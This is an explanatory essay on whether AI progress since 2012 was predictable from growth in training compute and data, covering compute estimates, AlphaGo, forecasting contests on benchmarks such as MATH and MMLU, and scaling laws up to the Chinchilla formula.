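# Whether recent AI progress is surprising given the growth in data and compute, and whether the methods have become simpler

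## The claim and the growth in compute and data behind it

Since 2012, most progress in artificial intelligence has come from one technique, training large neural networks on large amounts of data. These systems now recognise images, translate, play the board game Go better than any person and write working software. Over the same years, developers increased the computing power used for their largest systems about a billionfold. Researchers disagree about what these facts imply. Some think that the results are roughly what we should have expected from the growth in computing power and data, that the methods are simple and may have become simpler, and that past progress gives no reason to expect dramatic change. Others accept most of the same facts but expect much greater change.

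### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units that each compute an output from a weighted average of their inputs. The weights are the network's parameters, and large networks have hundreds of billions of them. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how training sets these parameters, which start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this over millions or trillions of examples. Loss is the average prediction error on material outside the training data, so lower is better.

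Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 100 tokens make about 75 English words, by Our World in Data's conversion. Until about 2017, the usual design for language was the recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with added components that help it retain information over longer stretches. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others.

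Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes it for particular tasks and for acceptable behavior, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

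A FLOP, or floating point operation, is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. These totals are so large that they need scientific notation, in which 3e23 means a 3 followed by 23 zeros.

### The argument and its mirror image

Put together from several writers who each defend a part of it, the argument runs:

1. The compute and data that developers put into AI systems grew enormously.
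2. Known regularities turn that growth into roughly the results that followed.
3. The methods did not become more sophisticated, and in some ways they became simpler.
4. So the results are not surprising.
5. So they give no reason to expect dramatic qualitative change.

"Surprising" in step 4 means surprising to someone who already knows how much compute and data went in. A forecaster who also has to guess those amounts has a harder job. "Qualitative change" means gaining a kind of ability that earlier systems lacked, rather than a higher score on the same test.

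AlexNet shows why people find the first three premises attractive. The University of Toronto network won the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition with 85 percent accuracy, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, and set off the present boom. Understanding AI finds few design differences between AlexNet and the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwritten digits. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. In the early 1990s, LeCun lacked the chips and images to train a network that large. Graphics processors and a competition set of 1.4 million labelled pictures later provided them.

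Others have made the same case for later systems. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* examines four breakthroughs, from AlexNet to the recent reasoning models, and argues that their underlying mechanisms all existed by the 1990s. The objective that drives pretraining goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning that dominates post-training goes back at least to methods from 1992. On Freethink's account, developers gained a new source of data to learn from each time. This version of the argument attributes more of the progress to data than to compute. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, defended premise 2 in a broad form, arguing that compute, data and algorithms predictably drive progress. Anyone who relies on better algorithms to forecast progress can't also treat them as negligible.

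The policy researcher Miles Brundage made the same argument about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Many observers saw the result as a leap, but Brundage thought it was not much of a surprise given the improvements in hardware and data and the effort that went in, according to the blogger srconstantin's *Performance trends in AI* (2017). Estimates of training compute give his view some support. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee took 1.9e21 FLOP to train. That is nearly 700,000 times the 2.8e15 FLOP used for the Atari-playing system that DeepMind had published a little over two years earlier, although the two systems played very different games.

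But compute doesn't explain every advance in the same record. AlphaZero, DeepMind's simpler and stronger successor to AlphaGo from December 2017, took about 1.1e20 FLOP, a seventeenth of what AlphaGo had needed. The original transformer took 7.4e18 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute used for a well-known LSTM translation system from 2014, and translated better. So premise 2 has to allow for methods that do more with the same compute. How much those methods contributed is a separate question.

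Premise 3 matters to the argument because it bears on whether AI could advance in a sudden leap. A leap looks less likely if progress came from applying more compute and data to familiar methods than if it came from rare insights, since the next insight could arrive at any time. The safety researcher Adam Gleave reasoned this way in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019). He attributed the field's advance to "some pretty simple algorithms and a lot of compute" and thought discontinuous progress extremely unlikely. He added that well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on compute, so a sudden increase in hardware would not cause a jump either.

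In the same interview, however, Gleave called very fast exponential growth plausible, fast enough for the whole economy to double within months, and he did not conclude that the future would be undramatic. Smooth progress can still be fast, and if it continues long enough, it may produce results very different from those at the start. The inference to step 5 looks like the weakest part of the argument. Steps 1 to 4 are about the past and step 5 is about the future, and the first four don't establish that the inputs will stop growing or that more of them will only produce more of the same.

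The same three premises also support the opposite reading. If simple methods kept improving over an enormous increase in scale, then progress so far did not require a theory of intelligence, and further progress may not require one either. The essayist Gwern, writing about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used the phrase "blessings of scale" to describe how the faults of simple networks fade, and the networks become more general, when developers make them very large and train them on very large datasets. Many researchers had thought that fixing those faults would require complicated architectures and clever algorithms. Ngo (2023), in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, likewise attributes the gains mainly to scaling up simple algorithms, and notes that most experts did not foresee them.

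On this reading, the simplicity of the methods is alarming because a crude system that improves whenever it gets bigger probably isn't near its limit, while a complicated one that has been tuned for years may be. The two camps can therefore agree about AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 and still disagree about what comes next. They disagree about whether the regularities in premise 2 hold outside the measured range, and whether steady improvement in a measured quantity can bring new kinds of ability.

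### Counting the compute

For most language models a short formula gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting operations. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

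6 × 175,000,000,000 × 300,000,000,000 ≈ 3.15e23 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.1e23.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. With its 36 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 4.8e24 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's dataset. Using all 235 billion would overstate the compute more than tenfold. The formula also covers only pretraining, not the extra compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them.

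### The record since 2012

The table below shows the growth in compute and data from AlexNet to the largest published estimates. The compute figures all come from Epoch AI. Those up to GPT-3 are from its record of notable models, those for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Grok-3 are from its list of the largest models, and the one for Grok 4 is from its summary of its findings. The text datasets are in its companion record. AlexNet trained on about 1.2 million of the competition's 1.4 million images, and the organisers kept the rest for validation and testing. The multiples of AlexNet are each figure divided by AlexNet's.

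| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 4.7e17 | 1 | 1.2 million images |
| Seq2Seq LSTM (translation) | September 2014 | 5.6e19 | 120 | 650 million tokens |
| Transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 7.4e18 | 16 | 1.9 billion tokens |
| GPT-2 (text) | February 2019 | 1.9e21 | 4,000 | 11 billion tokens |
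| GPT-3 (text) | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 660,000 | 370 billion tokens |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 45 million | 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1-405B (text) | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 81 million | 16 trillion tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 980 million | no estimate listed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 1.1 billion | no estimate listed |

Some sources still give an older figure of about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2, roughly double the one here. The difference hardly matters to the argument because the values in the column span nine powers of ten.

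The yearly growth rate of training compute depends slightly on which models one counts. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year for notable models of every kind since 2010. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended summarising the recent trend as a factor of four to five a year, after an earlier study had found about four for 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a factor of five a year for frontier language models since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four to six. At a factor of five, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the period.

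Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Filan that hardware efficiency had improved by around 35 percent a year, and that the largest factor by far was willingness to spend more money. Filan asked whether anything else important in the economy was growing its inputs so fast, and Sevilla could not think of an example.

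Data grew quickly too, at 3.7 times a year for language models by Epoch AI's estimate. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an earlier survey of about 200 models, found much slower growth of about 1.6 times a year for language and 1.3 times for images. It also found a break in the trend around 2014 or 2015, after which datasets became much bigger, but noted that its small sample might have produced the break. Comparing Llama 3.1-405B with GPT-3 shows the more recent shift towards data. Llama has 2.3 times as many parameters and was trained on about 53 times as many tokens, which multiply to almost exactly the 120-fold difference in compute.

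Dataset sizes are harder to compare than compute. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) points out that there is no universal unit. Image models count pictures and language models count tokens, so the jump from AlexNet's 1.2 million pictures to GPT-3's 370 billion tokens has no clear meaning. The count also includes only unique items, so a hundred photographs count as a hundred however many times a model trains on them. Applying the formula in reverse to GPT-2's compute implies that it trained on about 210 billion tokens from a dataset of 11 billion, or about nineteen passes over the same text, while GPT-3 made less than one full pass over its dataset.

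### How far to trust the figures

Developers used to publish the numbers of parameters and tokens, and they still do for open models such as Llama. For closed models, Epoch AI has to estimate compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4, or from leaks and public statements. Sevilla told Filan that the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, about 5e25 FLOP, could be off by a factor of five.

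When even those clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In Epoch AI's own checks, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A bigger problem here is that they depend on the assumption that compute predicts performance, so using them as evidence for premise 2 would be circular. The table therefore omits several well-known models with estimates of this kind, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also use a lot of compute when answering and may have a different relationship between training compute and scores.

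The estimates in the last rows of the table are not equally reliable. Epoch AI classes its figure for Grok-3, its first entry above 1e26 FLOP, as high-precision. Its Grok 4 estimate is less certain because it is based on known details about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much the developer, xAI, scaled up from there.

Not every developer kept scaling at the earlier rate. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer, each GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, but it used less.

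Public estimates of training compute seem to stop in 2025. Epoch AI's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and there seems to be no published figure for the closed frontier models of 2026. That gap is probably due more to secrecy than to a halt in growth, since the hardware for bigger runs exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is about 4.8e26 FLOP a month, nearly as much as Grok 4's entire training compute. Premise 1 is therefore secure for the years up to 2025. For the newest systems, whose results people now argue about, outsiders can see the data centres but can't tell how much of their capacity went into any one model.

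## What it means for progress to be surprising

A result is surprising to a person who gave it a low probability beforehand, so the same result can surprise one forecaster and not another, depending on what each knew and believed. Someone predicting in 2021 what an AI system would score on an exam in 2022 could be wrong about how much compute and data developers would use, or about what score those inputs would produce.

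We can ask whether the result was unexpected, whether the growth in inputs was unexpected, and whether the result would still have been unexpected to someone who knew the inputs. Step 4 of the argument, that the results are not surprising, concerns only the third question. A failed forecast doesn't refute it, because the forecaster may have been wrong only about the inputs.

### A worked example

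A hypothetical example shows how the two errors differ. A forecaster expects developers to use 10 times more compute for their next system, and expects each tenfold increase to add 5 points to its test score, so they forecast a rise of 5 points. Compute instead grows 1,000-fold, and the score rises 20 points, 15 more than forecast.

A 1,000-fold increase is three tenfold increases. If the forecaster had known about it, the same rule would have given:

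3 × 5 = 15 points

Of the 15 points of error, 10 come from underestimating the compute and 5 from underestimating what the compute would do. Only the 5 points count against step 4. Whether they are surprising depends on how confident the forecaster was in the rule. A 5-point miss is ordinary if the forecaster allowed a margin of 10 points either way, but surprising if the margin was 1 point.

The split also depends on which mistake we correct first. The true rate was 20 points over three tenfold increases, or about 6.7 points each. Correcting the rate first adds only 1.7 points to the forecast, and correcting the compute then adds 13.3. Step 4 assumes we know the compute, so we should correct the compute first here.

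Mistakes about compute can also mislead people looking back. Someone who saw the 20-point rise but believed that compute had grown only tenfold would credit each tenfold increase with 20 points, three times the true figure. AI Impacts applies this reasoning to real estimates, inferring that if people had been underestimating the growth of computing power, they had also been overestimating the returns on it.

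Surprise also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew every detail of a new training method could predict most of its results, so almost nothing would surprise them. Step 4 is only interesting if the forecaster knows the amounts of compute and data but not the new methods. If a method is unexpectedly good, the forecaster will then misjudge the results that those amounts produce.

### AlphaGo and its hardware

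Before playing Lee Sedol, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, in all five of their formal games. The president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argued that observers should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how large the jump was.

Adjusting for hardware makes the biggest difference. The smallest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage could find. AlphaGo used these processors to search through possible moves during a game, so the figures describe inference compute, the operations a trained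 model uses to produce its answers. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games to train on and a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, while Facebook's rival program had one or two people.

AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from about 2,200 in the smallest version to well over 3,000 in the largest, which is roughly the distance from amateur to professional. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score ten times as many game points as the opponent. The largest version used 280 times as many graphics processors as the smallest, or about eight doublings. Each doubling came with roughly 100 Elo points, so the rating grew only linearly while the hardware grew exponentially.

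Elo is a logarithmic scale, which can make that return look poor. Each additional 100 points multiplies the expected ratio of wins to losses by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in that ratio. Whether AlphaGo's gains look steady or explosive depends on whether one plots Elo or the ratio.

Brundage couldn't compare AlphaGo with its rivals on identical hardware, but he thought it would probably still have had some advantage. He also pointed out that AlphaGo beat every existing program even without its search, which suggests that its neural networks were an improvement. He wrote that it would be more impressive if DeepMind trained the program entirely through play against itself, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero less than two years later.

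Expectations before the Fan Hui match varied more than the press coverage suggested. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among those who thought a victory like this was still a decade or so away. In 2011, however, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go ratings and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by about one year. His method needed no estimate of hardware. But progress in Go had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, and Brundage thought an updated forecast would probably have given a later date.

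### The MATH and MMLU contests

Forecasting contests offer better evidence because participants commit to probabilities in advance. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reported on a contest that his research group commissioned in August 2021 from Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. Two of the contest's four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

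The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9 percent to 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected about 57 percent, and the best system scored 68 percent. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. According to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely.

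Hypermind's software made the miss look somewhat worse than it was, because it limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was a 40 percent chance that this was why the MMLU result fell outside his range. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH, because Steinhardt had also paid a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety for predictions without it, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Luck did play a part, since the record MATH score came out on the day the question closed.

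The errors went in both directions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system. An earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

Underestimating the growth in compute can't be the main reason the forecasters were wrong about MATH. They expected the score to rise by about 6 points over some ten months, and it rose by 43. Suppose they had assumed that compute would grow at its usual 4.4 times a year, and that scores rise by a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the invented example. Compute would then have had to grow roughly 10,000-fold in those ten months to produce the actual rise. By comparison, it grew about 70-fold from GPT-3 in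 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023.

Knowing about the data would probably have helped more. The record score came from Minerva, a Google language model whose training included 26 billion tokens of material relevant to mathematics, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). A forecaster who had known that a developer would train a model on this material might well have expected a higher score. But the growth figures for compute and data only record amounts, not the kind of data used. Based on the amounts alone, the MATH result was surprising, and it is one of the clearest cases against step 4.

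### What forecasters expected about compute

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that covered inputs to AI as well as results. Its 169 participants included experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that then took place, including progress on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

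| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result greatly surprised the superforecasters, while the QuALITY result hardly surprised the experts. The participants expected more progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. But that comparison covers all 38 questions with known answers, most of them on other subjects, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted these four results.

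The same people expected little growth in spending on compute. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. Epoch AI estimated that a large run in 2023 already cost $60 million. For 2030, the two groups' forecasts ranged from about $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

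Some of the forecasters' reasons were sensible at the time. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting their budgets, and recent research suggested that developers would run short of text before they could make good use of much larger models. One team expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. Instead, training compute kept growing at its earlier pace, mainly because developers spent more.

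These forecasters therefore underestimated both inputs and results, and underestimating the inputs may explain some of their surprise at the results. It is impossible to say how much, because they forecast scores and spending separately and did not have to state what score they would expect from a $100 million training run.

Cotra's own 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, can be used to split the error into parts. It estimated when AI might match human abilities by projecting effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If better methods halve the compute needed for the same performance, effective compute doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes John Crox's 2025 comparison of later data with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023.

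Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with a factor of 3.6 from compute and a factor of 3.0 from better methods. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.) They had expected methods to improve about 1.3-fold a year, so their forecast implied about 2.8-fold growth in compute. The forecast was fairly close for compute but far too low for methods, which accounted for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

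This matters for step 4 because perfect knowledge of future compute would have corrected only about a quarter of the error. Forecasts can also fail in different ways, since the 2022 tournament participants missed the growth in spending that Cotra and Davidson largely foresaw.

Contests about scores and spending leave out many things that people care about, such as whether a system can write a decent essay. Katja Grace surveyed machine learning researchers about such milestones in 2016 and again in 2022. Planned Obsolescence describes the 2016 answers as reasonably well calibrated, though games and robotics advanced more slowly than expected and language advanced faster. The 2022 answers were worse. The researchers expected that AI would need years to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

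### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts have been more accurate, at least those by people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
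| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting values make some of these forecasts seem to predict more progress than they did. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. The revenue figure was also out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even so, the forecasters expected fast progress. Their forecasts were nearly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two others and too high on one.

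They were not typical, however. Most had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The result suggests that someone with high expectations in late 2024 had little reason to be surprised by most of the 2025 scores, but it is weaker evidence about researchers in general. Even this group underestimated revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies went on to earn.

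In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts still underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

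But this gap of four years is based on very few problems. The benchmark's maintainers change the problems over time, and GPT-5.2 was scored on the set for the third quarter of 2025. A commenter on the post pointed out that this set had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The median forecast of 14 percent is about two problems out of 15, so the experts were wrong by about three problems. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that scores on later sets may be lower, although the question will still resolve at 33 percent or more. The experts were too cautious here, but we can't tell by how much from so few problems.

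Progress has also been slower than some forecasts predicted. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and then advances very quickly. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

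Compute growth, in contrast, was mostly on pace. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75 percent, while averaging by category gives the headline figure of about 65 percent. If compute grew roughly on schedule and the results were late, then compute improved results less than the scenario assumed, which is a conditional surprise in the opposite direction from the one on MATH.

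Three things weaken this reading. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, so the compute for individual models may have been behind schedule even though total compute was not. One of the largest shortfalls isn't really about 2025, because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the start of that year, which put the later values behind as well. The grading also stops at the end of 2025.

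### Was it only obvious afterwards?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a serious problem for step 4. Once the compute totals and scores are public, anyone can draw a curve through them. A writer can also keep adding adjustments for hardware, data and effort until no surprise remains. Brundage's discussion of the Fan Hui match is open to this criticism, since he wrote it after the match and did not quantify the adjustments for data and effort.

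Forecasts are the best defence against hindsight bias. They are most useful when they state what result to expect from given inputs, but only a few such forecasts exist.

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee began, Brundage published a projection based on DeepMind's tests, in which the program had two seconds per move. He extended the relation between hardware and Elo to the equivalent of about five minutes per move and got about 3,500 points, roughly Lee's level. He concluded that more hardware or thinking time might be enough by itself to bring AlphaGo to that level. AlphaGo won the match, which fits his projection but can't confirm it, because DeepMind had also been improving the algorithms. Game AI experts had made a looser forecast at a gathering about a year earlier. By one participant's account, they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could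 speed up progress in Go, which is what then happened.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that scores on the MATH benchmark, released in January 2021, rose very slowly as models got larger. It said that if the trend continued, substantial progress would require "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". Minerva reached 50 percent within eighteen months. It was trained on mathematical material, so it wasn't a test of scale alone, and the forecast may have been literally correct. But anyone who had relied on the forecast, or on the smooth trend between size and score behind it, to predict slow progress would have been badly wrong.

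Steinhardt did better a year later, in July 2022, when he and his research group spent an hour producing predictions for June 2023. He published the predictions and the group's reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Both results were well within the range he expected. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4 percent, fell at the 66th.

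Because he had listed the improvements he expected and how much each might add, he could also check his reasoning. On MMLU he had expected most of the gain to come from scaling up models, and it did, though he slightly underestimated the effect. On MATH he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He made these forecasts only weeks after Minerva had shown how quickly scores could rise, and they cover two benchmarks over one year. They show that an informed person could predict results from likely changes in models and data, but only over a short period.

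In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranked himself about level with the Metaculus crowd, ahead of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and further ahead of the superforecasters. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024. Minerva had scored within five points of that threshold by the end of June 2022. The superforecasters missed this result, and their general forecasting skill did not make up for the omission.

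Past forecasts give step 4 some support, mostly those from people who followed the field closely and forecast a year or less ahead. The 2021 MATH forecast is strong evidence against applying step 4 to every result. Some developers have made more exact conditional forecasts by measuring the loss of small models and extending the curve to predict the loss of a much larger one before training it.

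## What compute and data predict about a model's error

Loss is a better test of premise 2 than exam scores because pretraining directly optimizes it. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1.69 to about 18 percent.

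### How to make a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. To make one, developers first settle on a recipe: the design of the network, the training settings and the mix of text. They train a series of small models with it, record the compute and loss of each, and look for a curve that passes through the points. The usual choice is a power law:

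error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and a and b are constants the developers fit to the points. Multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −b, which is easy to extend.

Suppose that three small models trained with 1e18, 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP have errors of 1.00, 0.70 and 0.49. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 0.7. Two more tenfold increases should then give:

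0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

That is a prediction for a model trained with 1e22 FLOP, made before anyone has paid for it.

Most sentences in real text could have continued in several ways, so even a perfect model would sometimes give the next word a low probability, and some error is unavoidable. The power law describes only the error above this minimum. Nobody can observe the minimum, so developers have to estimate it from the same data points as the rest of the curve.

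### From digit recognition to language models

In 1993, researchers at Bell Labs used this method to estimate a network's error on a full dataset by fitting power laws to its errors on small subsets. Training a network like LeCun's on 60,000 handwritten digits could take three weeks, so people had been comparing new designs on small subsets, but the design that did best on a subset did not reliably do best on the full set.

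*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, reported power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. The pattern was therefore not limited to text or to one kind of network.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and the compute used to train it. They found a power law for each, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details such as the number of layers made little difference within a wide range. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, according to Wolfe in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

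Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry mostly followed this advice. Over the next two years, developers built models with 175 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters, and trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

DeepMind researchers checked the advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

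L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect model of the text.
- A and α (alpha) set how much error comes from the model's limited size, and how fast that error shrinks as N grows.
- B and β (beta) do the same for the limited amount of training data.

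The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18 percent, but neither changes E.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

For Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test the formula, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives:

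1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The smaller model has a lower loss because four fifths of GPT-3's error above the floor came from the data term. Shrinking the model to 70 billion parameters raises the loss by 0.022, but training it on 1.1 trillion more tokens lowers it by 0.088.

Chinchilla used almost twice GPT-3's compute, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing compute differently between parameters and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher is a fairer comparison because it used about the same compute as Chinchilla. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, barely better than GPT-3's, even though Gopher had 105 billion more parameters.

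This held for the actual models. Chinchilla had a lower error than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of those texts might have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, so they put more weight on other tests. Chinchilla also did better on most of those. However, they had only these two comparable large-scale runs, and a few other changes to the training method also helped Chinchilla.

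### What Kaplan's allocation got wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so ten times more compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. For a 1,000-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model roughly five times larger than theirs, trained on about a fifth of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules at 1e21 FLOP by training a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, the size given by Kaplan's rule, and one of 2.8 billion, the size given by their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

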